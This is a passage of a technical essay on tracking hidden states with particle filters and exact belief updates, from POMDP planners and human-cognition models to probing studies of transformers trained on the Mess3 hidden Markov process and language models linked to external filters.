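The number of particles needed in practice varied a lot between tasks. In Light Dark and a submarine chase, performance stopped improving at fewer than ten particles. In laser tag and a task that involved pursuing a moving target on a continuous plane, it kept improving with more particles.

Neither the theorem nor these experiments show that an agent can rely on so few particles as its only memory. Lim and colleagues' guarantee for repeated planning assumes that an exact filter processes the real observations between decisions. In the experiments, a separate particle filter with more particles did this. The planner uses the few particles to simulate futures. Each simulated observation is generated from one of those particles, so at least one of them fits it, whereas a real observation may fit none of them.

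Silver and Veness handle real observations by creating new particles. In Battleship, for instance, the program swaps two ships in an existing particle and keeps the new arrangement if it is legal. That works when the designer knows which changes produce plausible alternatives. It would not help with the encrypted bit, where a simulated ciphertext has less than one chance in 10⁶¹⁵ of matching the real one.

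Training can remove the need to maintain samples at all. In *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017) study robots that explore unknown places. They consider even the best online POMDP planners impractical for this task, because the belief covers too many possible maps. During training, an "oracle" program sees the true map and picks good actions, and the robot's policy learns to imitate them from its partial view. The policy never explicitly computes a posterior, but according to their analysis it competes with an imaginary oracle that implicitly maintains a posterior over maps. I expect the method to do badly in Light Dark, because the training oracle already sees the state and so never demonstrates going to the light to find it.

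### Students and tomato cans

Psychologists have used particle filters to model how people track a hidden state. Steyvers and Brown (2008), in *Inference in Dynamic Environments*, had 103 undergraduates watch an animation in which cans came out of one of four pipes behind a curtain. Each can landed near its pipe, with random scatter whose standard deviation was half the distance between pipes. After each can, the active pipe changed with a probability of 8%, 16% or 32%, depending on the condition. The students had to say which pipe had produced the latest can, in 12 blocks of 40 cans.

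The students were right about 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In the 8% condition they changed their answer 11 times per block on average, although the pipe changed only about three times. Some students reacted to nearly every stray can, others missed real changes, and both groups lost accuracy.

In Steyvers and Brown's model, each particle is a guess about the current pipe. To build the next set, the model picks an old particle at random, switches it to another pipe with probability α, and keeps it with a probability that increases the closer the can landed to that pipe. It repeats this until it has P particles, and its answer is the most common pipe among them. For each student, the researchers fitted one P and a separate α for each condition. Estimates of P ranged from 12 to 400 and averaged 110, and the model's accuracy stops improving at about 250. The average α was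 10.9%, 15.3% and 17.2% in the three conditions, so the students noticed that the rates differed but greatly underestimated the highest. Steyvers and Brown conclude that many students made nearly optimal inferences from a wrong estimate of how often the pipe changed.

This is weaker evidence for particles than it might seem. With only four pipes, a set of 110 particles matters only through the number of particles for each pipe. These counts have 234,136 possible combinations, and 18 bits are enough to identify any one of them, so the particle set is equivalent to a randomly rounded belief. The exact belief takes only three numbers. The model also approaches the exact filter as P grows, so a large fitted P shows that a student inferred well but is little evidence of how the student did it.

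Other studies look for behaviour that would distinguish samplers from exact reasoners. Abbott and Griffiths (2011), in *Exploring the Influence of Particle Filter Parameters on Order Effects*, examine why the order of the evidence affects people's judgments when most Bayesian models predict that it should not. A small set of particles can produce such effects because early evidence may eliminate a hypothesis that later evidence supports. Daw and Courville, in *The pigeon as particle filter*, apply sampling to animal learning, where the smooth curves that earlier theories explained turned out to be artefacts of averaging over many animals. Yi, Steyvers and Lee (2009), in *Modeling Human Performance in Restless Bandits with Particle Filters*, found that a simple particle filter accounted for most of the differences between individuals in a gambling task with changing payoffs.

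### When one sample is enough

Some experiments suggest that people use far fewer than 110 samples. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) discusses a task in which people learn two categories from examples and then sort seven new items. The answers averaged over people closely match a Bayesian model that weights every possible rule by its posterior probability, but each individual's answers do not. Each person seems to apply one rule, or a few, to all seven items, and more people use the more probable rules. A similar pattern appears when people estimate the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes. Their estimates are distributed like the posterior, whereas a full calculation would lead them all to the same best estimate.

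Vul and colleagues argue that this can be a good use of time. Suppose a person chooses between two options, and the better one is right with probability p. The person draws k samples from the posterior and picks the option that most of them favour. If q is the probability that the majority favours the better option, the choice is right with probability

q · p + (1 − q) · (1 − p)

For p = 0.7, choices based on one sample are correct 58% of the time, those based on three samples 61%, and those based on the full posterior 70%. The figures in the table are averages over all values of p from 0.5 to 1. They are based on the assumptions that a sample takes one second, carrying out a choice takes five, and a right choice wins a point while a wrong one loses one.

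| Samples per decision | Correct choices | Decisions per minute | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 6 | 2.6 |
| 101 | 74.8% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The exact posterior would give 75% accuracy, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. With these payoffs, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best when acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. This result assumes that another decision of similar value is always waiting. Someone deciding whether to have an operation has no such decision waiting, so they should think for longer.

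It also requires samples from the correct posterior. In a weighted particle filter that carried only one particle forward, observations would have no effect, because resampling a set of one always returns the same particle. So a person who draws one good sample when making a decision must have kept more than one particle in memory, such as a larger set of particles or a record of the evidence.

Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei, whom Vul and colleagues quote, regard a model with two samples per person as qualitatively different from a Bayesian one. Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater accept much of that difference and build on it. They argued in 2016 that the brain is a Bayesian sampler that neither represents nor calculates probabilities. On this view, more probable hypotheses come to mind more often, but the brain does not record how probable they are. They use this to explain why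 people who handle uncertainty well in perception make elementary mistakes with explicit probabilities, such as judging "A and B" more likely than A alone. The relative frequencies of samples would obey the laws of probability only if there were unlimited samples.

If they are right, the belief could still be read from such a brain in a limited sense. Anyone who could make it draw 100 independent samples could estimate each probability to within about 0.05. The posterior would be a property of the process that generates the samples, and the brain would not need to store it explicitly.

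### Whether sampling makes inference tractable

Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij objected in 2011 that approximation does not make an intractable problem tractable. Dagum and Luby had proved that approximating a posterior is NP-hard too. Psychologists had often answered the charge that Bayesian inference is too hard for brains by saying that brains only approximate it, but a theory that says only this has not explained how a brain could compute the approximation in time.

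Even a single sample can be hard to draw. In the earlier construction with the switch and the light, one sample from the posterior for the switch would almost certainly show whether the formula can be satisfied, so anyone who could draw it quickly could solve NP-complete problems quickly. Vul and colleagues assume in their calculation that each sample takes a fixed amount of computation, but in the worst case that amount is astronomical.

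Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij propose to remedy this by restricting the inputs. They say a psychologist should identify which features of a situation make the inference feasible, such as low treewidth or few possible values per variable, and then check that people's actual problems have them. The theory then makes the testable prediction that people will do worse when an experimenter removes such a feature.

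Vul and colleagues reply that sampling methods work for a large range of models and lose accuracy gradually when time is short. They add that a decision needs much less precision than an estimate of the posterior. This is a good answer to how many samples to draw, but it assumes that people can draw them, which the objection disputes. The two positions are compatible if people sample and mostly face problems where sampling is easy. Showing that this is the case would take the kind of analysis that Kwisthout and colleagues ask for.

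### What choices can reveal

A sampler and an exact reasoner can make the same choices. Suppose the posterior probability of an option is 0.7. A person who draws one sample picks that option 70% of the time. So does a person who knows the exact posterior and chooses options in proportion to their probabilities. An observer could not tell the two apart from any number of separate choices.

Patterns across related choices are more informative. In the categorisation task, a person who made a fresh random choice for each item would not have followed one rule through all seven, so the data are evidence against that kind of noise. But they are still consistent with a person storing the full posterior over rules, drawing one rule from it and using it throughout. Order effects are similarly inconclusive, because a deterministic filter with coarse rounding can produce them.

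Models without particles can also fit such behaviour. In an earlier study of how people predict a changing sequence, Steyvers and Brown used both a Bayesian model and a family of "fast and frugal" rules of thumb to describe differences between individuals. A good fit shows that a model's answers resemble people's, but not whether people's memory holds samples, rounded probabilities or a few recent observations. Finding that out would require measuring the memory itself, which is much easier in an artificial network than in a person.

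## Transformers trained on a three-state hidden process

Researchers can record every number that an artificial network computes and compare these numbers with the exact belief. Several groups have done this with small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. Exact filtering takes only polynomial time here, but the difficulty for a transformer is doing it in parallel. The filter computes each belief from the previous one, so 1,000 observations take 1,000 consecutive steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in the sequence at once, so it needs a method other than the plain recursion.

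### The Mess3 process

Most of these experiments use Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols, 0, 1 and 2. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. The resulting state then emits its own symbol with probability α and each of the other two with probability (1 − α)/2.

With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, an observer who starts with equal odds on the three states and sees a zero gives probability 0.6 to the first state, whose own symbol is 0. The probability that the process will be in that state at the next step is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48. A second zero gives weights of 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.288 for the first state and 0.52 × 0.2 = 0.104 for the other two together, so the posterior for the first state is 0.288/0.392, or 0.735. A third zero raises it to 0.788, and however long the run of zeros, it never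 exceeds 9/11, about 0.818.

The three probabilities add up to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each new symbol maps the whole triangle into a smaller triangle nearer one corner. Each of these three smaller triangles, one per symbol, contains three still smaller ones for the possible pairs of symbols, and so on. The beliefs that can occur therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

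### The fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this fractal inside a transformer. They trained a four-layer network to predict the next symbol of a Mess3 process with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. The training data contained only the symbols, not the hidden states. At each position in the sequence, the network holds 64 numbers, called activations, which its layers read and modify.

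For each input sequence, the researchers computed the exact belief b and recorded the activations a after the last layer. They then fitted a *linear probe*, which is an ordinary linear regression:

b ≈ W · a + c

W is a 3 × 64 table of weights and c is a list of three constants. The probe's estimates, plotted in the triangle, showed the fractal in fine detail. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02.

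A regression with so many weights might produce a spurious pattern, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. A probe fitted on 20% of the data did about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also missing at the start of training and emerged gradually.

These controls don't rule out the possibility that the network represents only forecasts of the next symbol, because in Mess3 the forecast determines the belief. For example, with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the probability that the next symbol is 0 equals 0.26 + 0.22b, where b is the probability of the first state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that no linear probe can be used to determine whether a network trained on Mess3 represents beliefs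 or only forecasts.

Shai and colleagues addressed this with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three starts can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the exact beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the beliefs the probe recovered (R² = 0.95), while distances between forecasts explained only 31%. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for bits after the next one. No single layer contained the full set of beliefs, so the probe worked only on the activations of all layers together.

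More training does not seem to make the match perfect. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained a similar network on Mess3 for 100 million steps, 100 times as many as in the original experiment. The probe's error fell fairly smoothly for about the first 30 million steps, later rose, and then began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't express the exact posterior, so the network may be converging to a nearby approximation.

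### Adding up the past

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how a one-layer network gets so close without a recursion. In a transformer layer, *attention* gives each position a weighted sum of vectors from that position and all earlier ones. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. In a one-layer network, each vector in the sum depends only on its own symbol and position, so a symbol's contribution can't depend on the symbols before it, whereas in a filter it does.

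Piotrowski and colleagues wrote down a natural approximation that fits this restriction. It starts from the long-run probability of each state s and adds one independent correction for each past symbol:

r(s) = P(s) + Σₙ [ P(s | the symbol n steps ago) − P(s) ]

Each correction is the change its symbol would cause if it were the only one observed. In Mess3, a symbol's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, so the correction from n steps ago has weight (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x = 0.15, the weights are 1, 0.55, 0.30, 0.17 and so on.

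One zero raises the probability of the first state from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. After two zeros, the rule gives 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.55 × 0.267 = 0.747.

| Zeros in a row | Exact belief in the first state | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.872 |
| very many | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The rule overshoots because it counts every zero as fresh news, although the first zero already made the second more likely.

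The trained networks matched this rule closely. The vectors that attention adds up formed three clusters, one for each symbol, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. The attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and decayed as (1 − 3x)ⁿ. After attention, the activations formed the fractal of the additive rule, not that of the exact beliefs. The feed-forward network then stretched some regions and compressed others until the pattern closely resembled the exact one. To match the exact beliefs in the example, it would have to turn 0.747 into 0.735 and 0.827 into 0.788. Piotrowski and colleagues do not have a mathematical description of this second stage.

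The predicted intermediate pattern fits well for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well the further α is from that range. At high values of α, the rule may not produce valid probabilities. With the first experiment's settings, x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, it gives the first state a value of 1.29 after two zeros.

The theory also predicts when one *attention head*, the unit that computes one weighted sum, is not enough. If x exceeds 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative, and the corrections have to alternate in sign. With x = 1/2, the process never stays where it is, so evidence for a state now is evidence against it at the next step. The weights are 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, but attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did worse in this case and recovered only part of the geometry. Networks with two heads solved the problem as predicted. One head handled symbols at even distances and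 the other those at odd distances, with vectors pointing the opposite way.

The additive rule works because the current state of Mess3 depends little on its distant past. For x up to 1/3, the mixing rate in Boyen and Koller's contraction theorem is 3x, so the theorem guarantees that old errors shrink by 1 − 3x, the same factor that appears in the attention weights. A network can therefore ignore distant symbols with little loss of accuracy. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar method in a one-layer transformer trained on another three-state process. The transformer's output weights almost exactly matched those of the best predictor that adds up one contribution from each of the latest eight symbols, and the match stopped improving at a window of about six. The network thus computes something close to a belief from something like a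 short window of symbols.

### What a probe can establish

A successful linear probe shows that the belief can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations to represent a different belief and check whether the network's predictions change to match.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran this test on the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They compared three ways of finding the directions in the activations that represent the belief. The first two were ordinary regression and ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They set the ridge penalty to the value that gave the best control over the predictions. For the third, they searched directly for directions that control the predictions, without trying to read the belief accurately.

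| Method | Squared error in reading the belief | Squared error in predictions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Using the most accurate probe to change the activations had almost no effect on the network's output. Ordinary regression had put over 91% of the probe's weight on a direction in which the activations hardly vary. Tiny variations in that direction correlate with the belief, but the network's output doesn't depend on them. More data would not have exposed the problem, because the probe had already been fitted to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols.

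The other two methods controlled the predictions well and found fairly similar directions, so the network does use something like the belief. But the triangles these methods recovered were visibly distorted, so the version that drives the predictions is probably less exact than the crisp fractal suggested. In Mess3, this test can't distinguish a belief from a forecast either.

Experiments on large language models that were not trained on such processes give similar results. Balcells and colleagues gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models. Probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination, and changing the activations to encode a different belief moved the predictions towards those that belief implied. In two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered more about the belief than a linear function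 of the forecast could. It is still unclear whether the models use this extra information for later predictions.

These models look better at filtering when judged by probes than when judged by their predictions. Qwen3.5-9B's median accuracy in each family matched that of a predictor that remembers only the latest three to five symbols. Dai and colleagues conclude from their own tests that language models approximate a short window and do not run a step-by-step filter. They also found cases in which a probe could read the belief but the model did not use it. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the belief well, but the prediction did not shift as the new belief required, even when they replaced all the activations at one position and layer with those from a different history.

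The two studies are compatible. In a process that forgets quickly, anything computed from the latest few symbols will correlate strongly with the exact belief, so a high R² alone isn't enough to tell whether a model is filtering or just using a good window of recent symbols. Ordinary-looking text is a harder test. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid an eight-state variable in such text, and the best single layer gave an R² of only 0.49. The probe identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

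### Larger processes

Exact filtering is trivial for Mess3. The prediction step takes nine multiplications, while Farrugia-Roberts's network has about 142,000 parameters. These experiments therefore test how a network filters without a recursion, not whether intractability makes it deviate from exact posteriors.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested larger beliefs by running five hidden processes at once and combining their outputs into a single symbol with 432 possible values. Nothing in the data indicated that there were five processes. A belief about each process takes two numbers, so five separate beliefs take ten, while a joint belief that allows for every correlation takes 242. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Networks large enough to hold the joint belief also learned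 the smaller representation.

Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information here, because the processes are independent. The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. Since the observer can't tell which symbols are genuine, the exact beliefs about the five processes become correlated. The networks still began by compressing their activations to about ten dimensions. When the noise was heavy, they added dimensions later in training and predicted better as a result. The networks thus first learned a product approximation like the one Boyen and Koller designed by hand, and corrected it only where the loss in accuracy was large enough.

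Two kinds of recurrent network, which process one symbol at a time and carry a state forward, gave partly similar results. Linear maps recovered the five separate beliefs from every recurrent network, but the larger networks spread the information over more dimensions. In another extension, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), two hidden processes influenced each other, and a transformer represented the belief about each process with an R² of at least 0.992.

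Even a joint process with 243 states takes only about 59,000 multiplications per exact update, so exact filtering was tractable for these networks too. Testing a network on an intractable filter is difficult because researchers need the exact belief to compare with the activations, and Shai and colleagues note that computing it becomes intractable as the process and the sequences grow. Encrypted observations might get around this, because researchers with the key could compute beliefs that the network could not.

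### When the layers run out

A shallow network can do well on Mess3 because old symbols soon stop mattering. With x = 0.15, a symbol from 20 steps ago has a weight of less than one in 100,000. In a shell game, by contrast, old observations never lose their importance. Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, and at each step the observer sees how someone has just rearranged them. An observer who knows where the ball started can follow it with one look-up per step and is always certain where it is. After missing one thorough shuffle, however, the observer can only guess from then on.

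Complexity theory suggests that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't play this game at every length. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) summarises the standard result that a single pass through such a network is equivalent to a circuit in the class TC⁰. These circuits have polynomially many gates, including majority-vote gates, and a number of layers that doesn't grow with the input. In the related class NC¹, the number of layers may grow in proportion to log n for an input of length n. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), tracking the state in a shell game is among the hardest problems in NC¹. No fixed-depth transformer can therefore do it at every length unless the two classes are equal. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are, but nobody has disproved it.

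A little extra depth removes this limit. A network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that for problems of this kind, the number of layers needed grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the input length, so the length a network can handle grows exponentially with its depth.

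Exact filtering of Mess3 can use the same trick, so the recursion is not the only exact method. Apart from the final rescaling, each symbol multiplies the belief by a 3 × 3 matrix, and one can multiply the matrices together in pairs before applying them to the belief. But a matrix has n² entries for n states, so this method takes far more memory and computation than updating a single belief when n is large. Piotrowski and colleagues' networks couldn't have used it because they had only one layer.

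*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes a further difficulty for transformers. Each time a transformer builds a new state from the previous one, the result moves to a deeper layer, so shallower layers can't use it when they process later symbols. Recurrent networks avoid this by feeding the state back in at the next step. *M²RNN* (2026) adds that the update has to be flexible enough, since several popular linear designs have the same limits as transformers. The limit to TC⁰ applies only to a single pass, and a transformer can perform more sequential steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back as input.

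### A filter outside the network

Designers can also leave the recursion to an ordinary program. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) connected a language model to an exact filter. The filter updates the belief after each action and observation, and the model chooses the next action using only the belief, not the history.

They tested this on a standard problem called Tiger, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens, gains 10 for opening the safe door, and loses 100 for opening the other. Listening correctly indicates which side the tiger is on 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. After two matching reports, the probability that the door is safe is 0.97 and the expected value is about +6.7, so it is worth listening again after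 the first report.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models, opened a door right after the first report in all 40 trials. It chose the safe door 80% of the time and lost 12 points on average. Asking the model to keep a written summary of its uncertainty made no difference. With the external filter, it listened 1.45 more times on average, chose the safe door 95% of the time, and earned a positive average score.

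This is modest evidence for external filters. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested only three of the seven methods they planned to compare, and the results did not clearly separate the methods in a larger task with 64 hidden states. The filter also had a correct model of the problem, which real agents often lack.

*Belief at Risk* (2026) divides the work differently, for cases where nobody can write down the probability of an observation, such as a paragraph of text. The language model reads each observation and assigns a probability to each hidden state. An external filter then combines these assessments over time and can give them less weight to allow for overconfidence.

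An external filter removes the limit on depth, because a program can take as many steps as there are observations, but it doesn't reduce the computation each step requires. In Chattopadhayay and Halder's larger task, each of six computers on a network was either vulnerable or secure, which gives the 64 states. A network of 100 computers would have as many states as the factory with 100 machines, too many for their program to list.
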